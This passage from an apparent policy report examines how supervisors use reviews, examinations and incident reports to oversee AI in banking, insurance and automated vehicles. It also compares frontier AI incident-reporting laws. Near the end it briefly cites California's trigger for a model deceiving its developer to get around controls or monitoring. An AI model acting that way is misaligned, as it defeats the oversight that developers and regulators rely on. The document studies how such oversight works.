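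APRA found that the boards of large firms were keen on the productivity that AI promised, but many directors did not yet have the technical knowledge to challenge what managers told them. Boards relied too heavily on vendors' presentations and summaries, and did not look closely enough at risks such as unpredictable model behaviour. Most British firms had also reported relying on vendors' assurances.

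The letter also casts some doubt on internal documents. Many internal audit and risk teams lacked the skills and tools to assess AI. Firms tended to check a model at a single point in time or check a sample of its work, although a model's performance can decline as conditions change. Few had continuous monitoring that would catch such a decline in time. Supervisors therefore have more reason to trust a critical internal audit than a favourable one, which may mean only that the auditors did not know what to look for.

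APRA also found that staff were using AI tools outside the controls their firms had approved. In many cases the firm had no technical barrier to this and relied on written policy or on detecting misuse afterwards. A reviewer would struggle to catch a loan officer pasting a bank statement into a chatbot, but can easily ask whether anything besides a written policy would have prevented it.

Unlike ASIC, APRA gave no numbers and wrote only of "many", "some" and "few" firms, so it is hard to tell whether the problem had become worse. ASIC judged that governance lagged behind AI use at two of 23 firms in 2023. By late 2025 APRA was describing such a lag as a common weakness among the largest institutions. The gap may have widened, as ASIC had feared, or APRA may have applied a stricter standard.

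### From good practice to guidelines in Singapore

The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, reviewed selected banks in mid-2024 to collect good practices and share them with the industry. It published them that December in *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* (2024). Most of the banks kept a formal AI inventory, and some had set up forums where staff from risk, legal, technology, audit and other departments oversaw AI together. Banks may well be better organised than the mix of firms ASIC examined, but a review designed to collect good practices will mostly report good practices, and this one doesn't show how many banks fell short.

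It is more useful as a guide to how firms can identify and record their AI. Like survey designers, the banks had struggled to decide what counts as AI. Most adapted the definition of a "model" in their existing risk rules, and some looked for uncertainty in a system's outputs. The team that controls model risk often made the final decision in doubtful cases. The banks' inventories also recorded what each system was approved to do, including its purpose and the country where the bank could use it. A reviewer can use this record to compare a system's approved use with its actual use.

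The banks rated each system by its impact on the bank and others, its complexity, and how far the bank relied on it. Less than a year later, in November 2025, the Authority drew on these few banks' practices to propose guidelines on AI risk management for all financial institutions, including insurers and fund managers. The guidelines would expect institutions to identify their AI, keep an inventory of it, and rate each use by the same three measures.

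An advantage of building rules this way is that nobody can call a practice impossible when several banks already follow it. The drawback is that the rules can leave out whatever the banks have overlooked. If none of the selected banks had found a good way to detect unapproved chatbots, the review would not have included one.

### What the FCA's paper rests on

Britain's FCA published examples of good and poor practice on 19 October 2026. A parliamentary committee had recommended at the start of the year that the regulator give firms practical guidance by year-end, according to LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), which carries an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins. The FCA's paper shows firms how existing rules apply to AI, covering governance, the ability to keep services running, and the treatment of customers, especially vulnerable ones.

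ASIC questioned a fixed group of firms, but the FCA drew on several sources instead. Its *AI in financial services* (2026) uses talks with industry, ordinary supervisory work, and the FCA's AI Lab, which includes an experimental sandbox and AI Live Testing, a scheme planned for two groups of roughly five to ten firms each. The FCA also invited contributions through an online survey, the AI Input Zone. A&O Shearman's *UK FCA re-opens AI input zone to gather views on AI practices* (2026) reports that the regulator particularly wanted to know what respondents considered "good" practice. In a June blog post, the FCA also asked firms where they were having difficulty.

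Much of this evidence therefore comes from volunteers. Firms apply to join a testing scheme or fill in an online form when they have something they are happy to discuss, and few will offer their own failures. Only the supervisory work is likely to have reached many firms that would have preferred not to take part. A volunteer's example of good practice shows that at least one firm can do it, but doesn't show how common the practice is.

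The paper's conclusions were still critical. Wraight (2026) reports in *Data Quality for AI Governance* that the FCA found governance lagging behind deployment, with weak oversight, unclear accountability and gaps in monitoring. O'Hanlon (2026) notes in *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers* that the regulator also warned of "overreliance" on AI providers. Volunteers tend to make an industry look better than it is, so these criticisms carry some weight. They also match what APRA found among large Australian firms.

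Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* say the FCA detected failings at more than 200 firms, and they expect supervision and enforcement to follow. Those firms would be most of the ones reviewed if the FCA had looked at 250, but a much smaller share if it had looked at several thousand.

The FCA also did a review that bears more directly on frontier capability risk. It examined how financial firms used the most advanced AI systems to search for security flaws. MLex's *Financial firms struggle to address AI-discovered cyber flaws, UK FCA says* (2026) reports that the FCA found firms were discovering flaws faster than they could fix them. A bank can count how many flaws the model has found in its systems and how many remain unfixed, and a supervisor can compare those counts across banks. These counts give a minimum for the model's ability to find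 flaws and show how exposed the banks would be if an attacker used a similar model.

### Notice, selection and delay

Firms know about a thematic review in advance and have time to prepare. A firm without an AI policy can write one in the weeks between the supervisor's letter and the deadline. The simplest safeguard is to ask when each document was written and to request earlier versions. A policy written the week after the letter arrived is mostly evidence of how the firm responded to the review.

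The firm also has much control over which papers it sends. ASIC asked for "relevant documents", and a cautious lawyer can read "relevant" narrowly. The report on the black box model reached ASIC anyway, but nobody outside the other firms knows what they held back. A supervisor could limit this choice by asking for every paper on AI that went to the risk committee in the past year, and for the committee's meeting agendas. The supervisor would then notice if a paper listed on an agenda was missing. The firm would still have to supply accurate agendas, but falsifying an agenda is a much bigger step than leaving out an embarrassing report.

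Publishing good practice makes the next review harder. LawFuel reports that Latham & Watkins advises firms to compare their AI use cases with the FCA's examples and be ready to show how they meet its expectations. Some firms will improve their controls, which is the purpose of the paper, but others will improve only their paperwork, and supervisors can find it hard to tell the difference from documents. Papers that a firm wrote before the FCA published its examples will be better evidence for some time. Firms that expect supervisors to read their committee papers may also write them more carefully, replacing a frank phrase like "black box" with "opportunities to enhance explainability".

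Delay is a greater problem with AI than with most subjects. In October 2024, ASIC described firms' AI use as of December 2023, when more than half of the generative AI use cases on its list were still in development. By the time other firms could read about them, many of those systems had probably gone live. Singapore and APRA each took roughly half a year. The FCA wants to become an "agentic regulator" that uses AI to analyse firms' activities and step in sooner, according to Law360's *FCA Plans 'Agentic' Shift To AI-Powered Supervision*. That could reduce the time spent reading, but a firm without an inventory of its AI systems will still need weeks to find out what it has.

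Outsiders can check very little of what a review reports, though they can check the arithmetic where a supervisor publishes its data. ASIC states that 92% of generative AI use cases dated from 2022 or later or were still in development, but its table gives 96%. The 92% is right only for those from 2023 or later. Nobody outside ASIC can check whether the black box case was typical or the worst of the 23. Withholding names probably makes firms more willing to cooperate, and the supervisor still knows who they are. But an applicant who was refused credit because of that model's score cannot find out that the lender could not explain it.

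## On-site examinations

Examiners can test how a model affects customers, which ASIC did not attempt in its review of Australian firms. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which enforces federal consumer finance law, has done this. Its *Supervisory Highlights* (January 2025) describes examinations of credit card and car lenders that used credit-scoring models, some built with machine learning. The examiners found that Black and Hispanic card applicants had worse outcomes than white applicants. They then built alternative models that seemed able to narrow the gap while predicting about as well as the originals. The lenders had not searched adequately for such models, so even an honest lender could not have described them in a survey.

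### Records and interviews

Examiners have the legal power to demand records and question staff. The consumer lender whose loan officers use a public chatbot can ignore a voluntary questionnaire, but it must give an examiner its loan files, its contracts and the data behind its models. Examiners can do much of this work at their own desks once they have the data, so the right to visit matters most for learning about things that nobody has written down.

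Examiners might start with the lender's AI inventory, choose some of the models on it and read their documentation. They can also start with thirty recent loan files and ask how each recommendation was made. The second method is more likely to lead them to the chatbot, because its summaries are in the files even though it isn't on the inventory.

Interviews work best when they concern a particular piece of work. A loan officer who is asked whether staff follow the AI policy will probably say yes, and one who is asked to process an application while the examiner watches can use the approved tool for the day. The examiner can then compare the summary from that application with those in last month's files and ask the officer to explain any differences.

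### Choosing which models to inspect

Examiners rarely have time to inspect every model, so they take a sample. Suppose that a bank's inventory lists 200 models, that ten of them are faulty, and that examiners pick 20 at random. The probability that they miss all ten is

C(190, 20) / C(200, 20) ≈ 0.34,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. They therefore find at least one faulty model with a probability of about 66%. To raise that to 95%, they would have to inspect 51 models.

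This assumes that examiners recognise every faulty model they inspect. If they recognise only half, the probability of finding at least one in a sample of 20 falls to about 40%. A supervisor that doubles its examiners' workload without training them may therefore gain less than it expects.

A complete inventory matters even more. If all ten faulty models are missing from it, examiners who sample from it will find none of them, however large the sample. If five are missing, a sample of 20 from the 195 listed models has a 42% chance of including a faulty one. The missing models may well be worse than the listed ones, because the bank probably hasn't tested a model that nobody registered.

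Examiners can check an inventory by looking for AI in places the inventory's authors did not control, such as vendors' invoices, network logs and interviews. Suppose they find 40 systems this way and 32 of them are on the bank's list of 200. The list then seems to cover 80% of what the bank uses, so the bank probably has about 250 systems:

200 × 40 / 32 = 250.

Biologists use a similar method to estimate the number of fish in a lake, marking some and checking how many of the next catch are marked. The method assumes that systems on the list are no easier to find than the others, but in a bank they usually are, because a system with a contract and a budget leaves an invoice and also tends to be registered. The true total is therefore probably above 250, and a chatbot on an employee's phone may appear in neither count.

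Examiners can concentrate on the models they think are riskiest instead of sampling at random. They will find more faults per day this way if their judgement is good, but the results won't be representative of all the bank's models. If examiners rely on the bank's own risk ratings, the bank also influences which models they inspect.

### Rebuilding a credit model

The card examinations concerned the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. Examiners look for disparate treatment, in which a lender uses race itself or a stand-in for it, such as a neighbourhood. They also look for disparate impact, in which a neutral-looking rule has worse results for one group and a less discriminatory rule could have met the lender's legitimate needs.

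The CFPB's examiners ran statistical analyses of the lenders' decisions about whom to accept and what to charge, because disparate impact can't be judged from a lender's policy or even from the model's code. Black and Hispanic applicants fared disproportionately badly. Certain scoring models contributed to the disparities across multiple card products, particularly for Black applicants. This seemed to be partly due to how the lenders had developed or implemented the models.

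A model that predicts defaults well may produce a gap of this kind because groups differ in income and credit history for reasons the lender did not create. To find out whether the lender could have done better, the examiners searched for less discriminatory alternatives, using freely available software that automatically adjusts a model to reduce disparities.

There are several ways to do this. A common one is to retrain the model to minimise

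prediction error + λ × gap between groups,

where λ is a number that sets how much the gap counts. At λ = 0 the software cares only about accuracy. As λ rises, it gives up a little accuracy wherever doing so narrows the gap. The analyst then compares the resulting models. Suppose the original accepts 60% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants, and one of the alternatives accepts 59% and 52% while predicting defaults almost equally well. The lender would have a hard time explaining why it needed the original.

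Such alternatives often exist because credit data contain many overlapping signals. Two variables may predict defaults equally well even though only one is closely related to race. Software designed only to maximize accuracy may select either one.

When the CFPB's examiners looked for alternatives to a lender's models, they kept the lender's own credit strategy, machine-learning algorithm and external settings. This was sensible because the lender could not then dismiss an alternative as a model for some other business. For most of the models they reviewed, the examiners found a potential alternative that appeared to reduce disparities meaningfully with comparable predictive performance.

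The finding has weaknesses. The CFPB published no figures for the disparities or the loss of accuracy, so readers cannot judge what it meant by "meaningfully" or "comparable". Past data show repayment only for people who received credit. An alternative model would accept some applicants whom the lender had rejected, and nobody knows whether they would have repaid. The examiners seem to have recognised that their evidence was only suggestive. They ordered the lenders to carry out a proper search of their own rather than adopt the alternatives.

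### A thousand variables

Some of the car lenders' models used more than a thousand input variables, including many not traditionally used to score credit. With so many inputs, it is hard to monitor whether any of them, alone or in combination, stands in for race or another protected characteristic.

The lenders had no process that ensured an adequate review of variables before they went into the models. They kept an input if their analysis suggested it made any contribution to accuracy, and did not have to assess how large that contribution was. They even kept some inputs that may have predicted protected characteristics, without considering replacements that might have been accurate enough.

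Complex models also caused problems with refusal letters. An American lender must give rejected applicants specific reasons that accurately describe the factors it considered. If its model is very complex, it may use a second program to estimate which inputs mattered most, but the CFPB accepts this only if the lender can show that the estimates are accurate. The car lenders had not validated their methods for making these estimates.

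An examiner with access to the model can test whether a letter refusing credit gives the real reason. If the stated reason is a short credit history, the examiner can lengthen the history in the data and run the model again. If the score hardly changes, the stated reason is probably wrong, although one such test is not conclusive because variables can also affect the score in combination. A survey would miss this kind of error if the lender believed its own letters.

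### What the lenders had to fix

The CFPB's examiners told the card lenders to test their models for disparities. Lenders that found any had to record the business need the model served, set a benchmark for meeting that need, and consider a range of alternatives. If the need was accuracy in predicting defaults, the lender had to measure how much accuracy each alternative lost and record why it chose its model. The car lenders had to review variables before using them and test how they selected reasons for refusals.

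These are mostly changes to procedure. When the report came out, the card lenders had begun to develop ways of searching for alternatives, and examiners were still reviewing the car lenders' proposed policies and reports on their explanation methods. These changes don't show that any more applicants received cards. Examiners would have to return after a year or so and repeat the statistical analysis to find that out.

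They may not have had the chance, because in February 2025 the Bureau's new acting director ordered staff to stop examination work. In April, an internal memo set out plans to halve the number of examinations and to end bias assessments based solely on statistical evidence. The card examinations had depended heavily on such evidence. Another supervisor could still copy the method, but an examination programme needs political support until firms have finished making the fixes, and this one seems to have lost that support within weeks of publishing its results.

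### The insurance commissioners' tool

US states supervise insurers. They already carry out market conduct examinations, which look at how an insurer treats its customers, and financial examinations, which look at whether it can pay its debts. The states' shared body, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), has been developing a set of AI questions for both. In the summer of 2026, it renamed the set from the AI Systems Evaluation Tool to the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement. States can choose whether to use the questions and can change the wording.

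The September 2026 draft, NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Evaluation Supplement*, has four parts, or exhibits.

| Exhibit | What the insurer supplies |
|---|---|
| A | The number of AI systems it uses in 13 areas of business, such as underwriting and claims; how many models directly affect consumers or have a material financial effect; a model inventory |
| B | An account of how it governs AI, as a narrative or a checklist |
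| C | Fifteen details about each high-risk model, including its purpose, its limitations and the date of its last test |
| D | The sources of up to 25 kinds of data, from income to aerial imagery and social media |

A regulator may start with Exhibit A and stop there if the insurer's use of AI turns out to be limited or low-risk. This saves both sides work, but it relies heavily on the insurer's first answers being accurate.

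Some of the definitions also leave gaps. A model has a "direct consumer impact" if it makes a decision or suggests one to a human. A system that only provides information counts as "support". Software that summarises a claim for an insurance adjuster could therefore stay out of the consumer-impact columns, even if it regularly left out the evidence in the claimant's favour. The insurer would still have to count the software in its total number of systems, but a regulator reading the form would have little reason to ask about it. The loan officers' chatbot would pose the same problem.

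The insurer also sets the criteria for "high risk", and so decides which models Exhibit C covers. It may set the threshold for a material financial effect too, if the regulator does not. The draft offers some protection against abuse, because regulators can ask how the insurer rates risk and want it to rate inherent risk, meaning the risk before any controls. An insurer therefore should not rate a claims model as low-risk just because an employee reviews its output.

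### Insurers' objections and the regulators' replies

Twelve states piloted the AI Systems Evaluation Tool between March and September 2026, according to NAIC's *Meeting Summary Report* (2026): California, Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. Eight trade associations (ACLI, AHIP, APCIA, BCBSA, CAI, IRI, NAMIC and RAA) had objected to the pilot in a joint letter in December 2025, *NAIC Big Data and AI (H) Working Group's AI Systems Evaluation Tool* (2025). They complained that it was voluntary for regulators but compulsory for companies, had no defined duration, and could apparently lead to penalties for what insurers disclosed. They wanted participation to be voluntary and the answers to be used only to improve the tool, as in three earlier NAIC pilots.

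The regulators made some concessions on process. NAIC's *AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot* (2026), a draft plan from February, named the states participating at that point, gave an end date and scheduled public sessions on a new version before the pilot began. The regulators did not offer insurers immunity, and the plan left states free to take other regulatory action on AI. Whether an insurer had to take part could depend on the state. The law firm Foley reports in *What To Do If You Receive an NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool* that states planned to "leverage their exam authority" to keep the answers confidential.

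The insurers' concern about penalties was reasonable, because a pilot is a poor test of a questionnaire if lawyers write guarded answers. But with a promise of immunity, an insurer could have disclosed that its model was wrongly rejecting claims and then sought protection from penalties. The regulators could have promised not to punish incomplete or clumsy answers during the pilot, while keeping the right to act on harm to policyholders.

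Life insurers also tried to narrow the questions through their trade association, ACLI. Its *AI Systems Evaluation Tool 2.0* (2025) proposed that regulators start with a shorter Exhibit A, drop Exhibit D entirely and exclude algorithms that do not make autonomous decisions. That exclusion would have left out most of the algorithms that matter, since an insurer can keep a person in charge of every decision and still have that person follow the model nearly every time. The regulators refused it because such algorithms influence decisions, according to the minutes in NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2025). They also kept Exhibit D.

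The life insurers asked regulators to accept any answers an insurer had given another state within the past 12 months. After one regulator pointed out how quickly companies' operations change, the regulators agreed only that they "may accept" earlier answers that were still current and applicable. That seems right for AI, because a year-old answer could describe a system the insurer has since replaced.

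### An examination or a longer questionnaire?

States differ in how much they use the tool as an examination. According to the minutes of an August meeting, published by NAIC (2026), some states used it in market conduct or financial examinations they had already planned, while others sent it out as an ad hoc questionnaire. Examiners in a planned examination can follow up an insurer's answer with a request for files, an interview or a test, whereas the ad hoc questionnaire is a detailed survey with some legal force.

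The draft calls its parts "exhibit questionnaires". In Exhibit C, the insurer has to "discuss" how it tests a model's outputs and give the date of the last test. None of the four exhibits has the examiner run the model or compare its decisions with what happened to customers, as the CFPB did. An insurer with a well-written programme could therefore complete all four without the regulator noticing that its claims model performs badly.

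The tool is more useful as preparation for an examination. NAIC's *AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* summarises changes prompted by the pilot that help with this. Regulators now explicitly request a model inventory, from which examiners can draw a sample. Insurers that complete the checklist must name the document and page that support each answer, so an examiner can find an unsupported answer in minutes. They must also explain how they oversee models from vendors.

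These changes are the clearest results of the pilot so far, but they concern the questionnaire and show little of what the twelve states learned about insurers. A Florida regulator told the August meeting that the process had been effective because the states collaborated. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether the insurers' answers were true. The states could have checked by fully examining the models of a few insurers that answered the questionnaire. Knowing the share of answers that proved accurate would have been more useful than another round of comments on the wording. The regulators planned to consider a final version of the questionnaire for adoption at their autumn meeting.

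At the August meeting, Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, a credit rating agency that specialises in insurance, said that two companies can have the same policy but very different governance in practice. He considered a monitoring dashboard weak evidence if it never leads to a change. He suggested that a company should be able to show examiners, if asked, a case in which a person challenged a model's result, changed it or stopped the process, and what the company did when a vendor altered a system.

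Imsirovic reported that when he asks insurers about governance, their most consistent answer is that a human is in the loop, but that he mostly hears this in conversation and has seen little documentation. ASIC had found that the phrase could mean almost anything. An examiner could test this by asking for the last hundred claims that the model recommended rejecting and counting how many the adjusters paid. A firm would find this test hard to pass with paperwork alone. If the adjusters paid none, the model may be excellent or they may be approving whatever it recommends, and reading ten of the files should help to tell which.

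### Observation by invitation

Britain's FCA takes a gentler approach with its AI Live Testing scheme, in which firms apply to test a system with the regulator's support. The FCA can see how the system behaves in use and ask questions of the people who run it, so the scheme is closer to an examination than to a survey.

But the firm decides whether to apply and which system to bring. The consumer lender might apply with a new fraud-detection model that it has tested carefully and wants to show off, and the FCA could watch this model for months without learning about the loan officers' chatbot. The regulator's staff do learn how real systems fail and which records to request, and they can use this knowledge later at firms that did not apply.

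### How long the findings last

An on-site examination shows how a firm operates on the days the examiners are there. Their findings about a loan stay accurate for longer than their findings about an AI system, because the loan's terms mostly stay the same. A vendor can update an AI model overnight and change how the system behaves, even if the firm does nothing.

A firm can also change what a system can do without changing the model. Imsirovic cited tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which frontier models did 59% better on simulated cyberattacks after the testers raised the computing budget tenfold, with no retraining. A bank could similarly make an approved model more capable by giving it more time, better tools or wider permissions. The system the bank was running would then be quite different from the one the examiner had approved.

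New uses of AI can also spread between visits. According to research by the Institute with the Bank of England that Imsirovic described, the number of servers through which AI agents can execute payments grew from about 46 to more than 1,200 in one year. An examiner who asked a bank about payment agents at the start of that year might have been told, truthfully, that it had none.

Because supervisors can't examine every firm every month, they could require firms to report changes that would make an earlier finding unreliable, such as a new model version, new access to payments or the removal of a human approval step. Examiners could then return after an important change and check at the next visit whether the firm had reported every such change.

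Connecticut, one of the pilot states, seems to be moving towards continuous checks. In December 2026 it proposed ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims, and a requirement that insurers have mechanisms to halt unauthorised AI actions (Rodriguez, 2026, *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*). If insurers run the tests themselves, examiners will have more recent results to work with, but will still need to repeat some of the tests.

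### Cost, skills, notice and confidentiality

An examination like the CFPB's requires both people who can rebuild a credit model and people who understand lending law. The Bureau brought together examiners, lawyers, economists and technologists, and set up a programme to hire the technologists. Few supervisors can staff such a team for every firm.

The insurance commissioners have fewer specialists. In December 2025, an NAIC official said the drafting group had kept a single tool for both kinds of examination partly because regulators lacked the resources for two. One purpose of the pilot was to find out what further training regulators needed. A questionnaire is attractive because examiners who can't test a model can still read an answer about it, though they may not recognise a bad one.

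Examining a model is harder still when a vendor supplied it. The lender's contract may give it no access to the credit model's code or training data, so it can't show them to examiners. Examiners can still test the model on invented applicants, changing one detail at a time, if the contract allows it. Imsirovic told the commissioners that insurers can find it hard to get testing rights and notice of important updates from vendors. A supervisor could help by telling firms not to use a model for important decisions unless examiners may test it.

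Firms usually know that examiners are coming, and how much this weakens an examination depends on the type of evidence. A manager can tell loan officers to stop using the chatbot for two weeks, which makes interviews and observation less reliable. But a lender can't hide whom it refused last year without falsifying its records. Advance notice would therefore have done little harm to the statistical part of the CFPB's examinations, as long as the lenders preserved their data. To find unapproved tools, examiners would do better to request the network logs on the day they announce the visit, before anyone has had time to remove evidence.

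Confidentiality helps examiners obtain records that a firm would never publish. Regulators stopped presenting the tool as a supplement to reviews of products and forms because insurers were worried about confidentiality. An industry representative had warned the regulators that many states offer little of it when they review insurers' rates. Examination laws generally give more protection, though the details vary by state. InsuranceNewsNet reported in *NAIC group nearly set to kick off pilot test* that officials acknowledged before the pilot that some of what they learned might stay confidential.

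Supervisors could publish much more than they do without naming firms. The CFPB generally refers to "institutions" in the plural, even when a finding may concern only one, so its account of the card lenders might describe one company or a dozen. It could have reported, without identifying anyone, how many models its examiners rebuilt and how far the typical disparity fell. Other supervisors would then have some idea whether the method was worth the cost of hiring data scientists.

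## Incident reports

A supervisor that examines a firm every year or two will miss a failure that happens the week after its examiners leave. Incident reports can fill that gap, because the firm has to tell the supervisor soon after something goes wrong.

### From event to report

Suppose the loan officers' chatbot leaves an applicant's irregular income out of a summary, and the lender refuses a loan it should have made. The supervisor will learn of this from an incident report only if someone at the lender notices the mistake, and the lender then judges that it fits the legal definition of an incident and reports it fully and on time.

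Say that firms notice half of all such events, judge half of those to be reportable, and properly report 60% of the ones they judge reportable. The share that reaches the supervisor is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.15.

The supervisor therefore gets a proper report of 15 events in every 100. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why fines for failing to report have a limited effect. If fines made firms report everything they judged reportable, the share would rise to 25%. If firms also stopped reading the definition narrowly, it would rise to 50%, but no further, because firms can't report events they don't notice.

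The same arithmetic makes trends in reports hard to interpret. With 1,000 events a year, the supervisor gets 150 reports. If firms then install better monitoring and notice 80% of events, the supervisor gets 240. If the number of events also falls to 800, it gets 192, so reports rise by 28% from the original 150 even though events fell by 20%.

Comparing firms by the number of reports they file is just as risky. A firm that has 100 incidents and notices 90 of them may file more reports than one that has 300 and notices 60. If a supervisor treated the first firm as more dangerous, both firms would have a reason to look less closely for incidents.

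### Crash reports for automated vehicles

The most developed incident-reporting system for AI covers cars. Before 2021, the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), had few timely sources of information about crashes involving automated driving, and these varied by manufacturer. In June 2021 it served a standing general order on crash reporting on 108 companies, including carmakers, software firms and ride-hailing companies, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). The order covers systems that drive the car themselves and "Level 2" systems, which assist a driver who has to keep watching the road.

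Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements for Automated Driving* explains that a company must report a crash if the driving system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before it and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, or involved a pedestrian or another vulnerable road user. Without the 30-second window, the company could say that a human was driving if the system handed back control just before impact. The company doesn't have to decide whether its software was to blame, which removes most of the judgement from the second step of the chain.

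NHTSA amended the order in 2021, 2023 and 2025. The first amendment changed nothing of substance. The third took effect on 16 June 2025, according to a Department of Transportation filing, and gave companies five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes. It also narrowed the reporting rules for cars with Level 2 systems. According to Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*, companies now have to report a crash in which the car was towed away only if it also killed someone, sent someone to hospital, struck a vulnerable road user or set off an air bag. Consumer Reports thought NHTSA should have dealt with underreporting instead.

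The complaint seems fair, because a crash that wrecks a car and hurts nobody is the closest thing to a near miss that the order covered, and the same fault at a higher speed might have killed the driver. Anyone who compares the figures from before and after June 2025 also has to allow for the crashes missing from the later figures.

Companies also still differ in how reliably they learn of incidents. Some carmakers receive crash data from their cars automatically, while others may hear of a crash only when an owner complains. The companies with the best data links can therefore appear to have the most crashes.

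### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023, a car in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped with her underneath. It then started moving and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise filed its one-day report on 3 October without mentioning the dragging. Earlier that day, it had given NHTSA a video that included what happened after the crash, according to its settlement with the agency. The ten-day update also left out the dragging, and Cruise disclosed it in a further report the next month, according to the Products Liability Law Reporter.

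By then, California's Department of Motor Vehicles had, by its own account, learned from another agency that the car had moved again. It asked Cruise for the full footage and suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise later published a law firm's report on the company's conduct, which Engadget's *GM's Cruise fined $1.5 million for omitting details* describes. According to the report, executives played the video to officials the day after the crash, but a poor internet connection disrupted it, and nobody from Cruise told the officials what they had missed.

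Cruise paid NHTSA $1.5 million and agreed to two years of extra reporting. California's utilities commission had already fined it $112,500, according to SFist's *Feds Issue Consent Order to Cruise With $1.5 Million Penalty* (2024). Cruise told NHTSA it had conducted a reasonable review in good faith, but in a separate criminal case it admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay $500,000 (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*).

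The fines total just over $2.1 million, much less than the $8 million to $12 million that General Motors reportedly paid the injured woman. Cruise probably lost more from suspending its driverless cars nationwide. Chapman (2024) reported for the Associated Press that the suspension came after California's regulators called the cars a danger to the public. Because that loss resulted from the regulators finding out, it may have done more than the fines to persuade other companies to report fully.

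NHTSA had the video before it received the misleading report. An official who watched the whole video and compared it with the report could have caught the omission that day. Supervisors of AI firms could similarly require the system's logs along with the written account, and have someone read both.

Reports can also be complete but late. In August 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla because many of its crash reports had arrived several months or more after the crash, when the order allowed one or five days after the company learned of the crash. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. NHTSA can't check that explanation from the report dates alone, so it would need Tesla's server records, which should show when the data from each crash came in and who opened them.

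### Harm that hospitals did not report

NHTSA doesn't know how many crashes go unreported. American hospitals are one of the few places where someone has counted unreported incidents, because medical records describe what happened to patients whether or not anyone filed a report.

In a 2010 study by the inspector general's office of the US health department, doctors reviewed the records of 780 patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people, who had left hospital in October 2008. They found that 13.5% had suffered serious harm from their care and another 13.5% temporary harm. The office then checked whether the hospitals' own reporting systems contained these events. *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) found that staff had reported 14% of them.

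Hospital managers attributed most of the gap to the second step of the chain. Roughly three-fifths of all the harms were of a kind that staff did not regard as reportable, and another quarter were of a kind that staff usually reported but had not this time. To close most of the gap, the hospitals needed a clearer list of what to report rather than threats of punishment.

The inspectorate repeated the study with patients from October 2018 and reported in 2025 that hospitals had failed to capture half of the harm. This is an improvement if both studies counted captured events in the same way. But in both studies, staff reported to their own hospitals. An outside supervisor would hear of even fewer events, because the hospital then decides what to pass on.

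AI developers store transcripts of what their models did in tests, and a reviewer can search them for events that nobody reported. Where no transcripts exist, a supervisor can still estimate the number of unreported events by comparing two independent lists of incidents.

### What aviation offers pilots

A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude and corrects the mistake has usually hurt nobody, and may reasonably expect that nobody will find out. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report such mistakes to NASA, which has no power over their licences. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which does have that power, had first tried to collect the reports itself, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the body that could ground them.

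NASA removes names and other identifying details from pilots' reports before it passes on what it has learned. The FAA promises not to use a report against the pilot who filed it. If the FAA learns of the mistake from another source, such as a radar record, it will still waive the fine or suspension as long as the pilot reported the mistake within ten days.

The FAA waives the penalty only if the violation was inadvertent and the pilot has not broken the rules in the past five years. It does not waive penalties for crimes or accidents, and even when it waives a penalty, it can still put the violation on record.

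The reports help supervisors learn how mistakes happen but not how often, because filing is voluntary and one event may produce four reports or none. A supervisor that wants to know both needs a compulsory system for serious events alongside the voluntary one.

### What frontier developers must report

The main laws on frontier AI differ more in their deadlines than in what they cover.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and code of practice) |
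|---|---|---|---|
| Triggers | Death or injury from unauthorised access to a model's weights, or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; certain deception of the developer by a model | The same | Death or serious harm to health; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
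| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, police or another suitable authority | New office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who steals them can run the model. The law firm O'Melveny notes that California's penalties apply only to large developers. eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing* gives New York's penalties.

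New York's 72-hour reporting deadline is much shorter than California's 15 days, but each applies only to events that meet the state's definition of an incident. Three of California's four triggers require that someone has already been harmed. The fourth covers a model that uses deceptive techniques to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, but only outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

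California also requires very little in a report. The statute's text, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, lists the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* lists the same contents for New York. A developer that learns more after filing in California "may" amend its report. Under that rule, Cruise could have left its first account unchanged, unless the omission made the account materially false or misleading.

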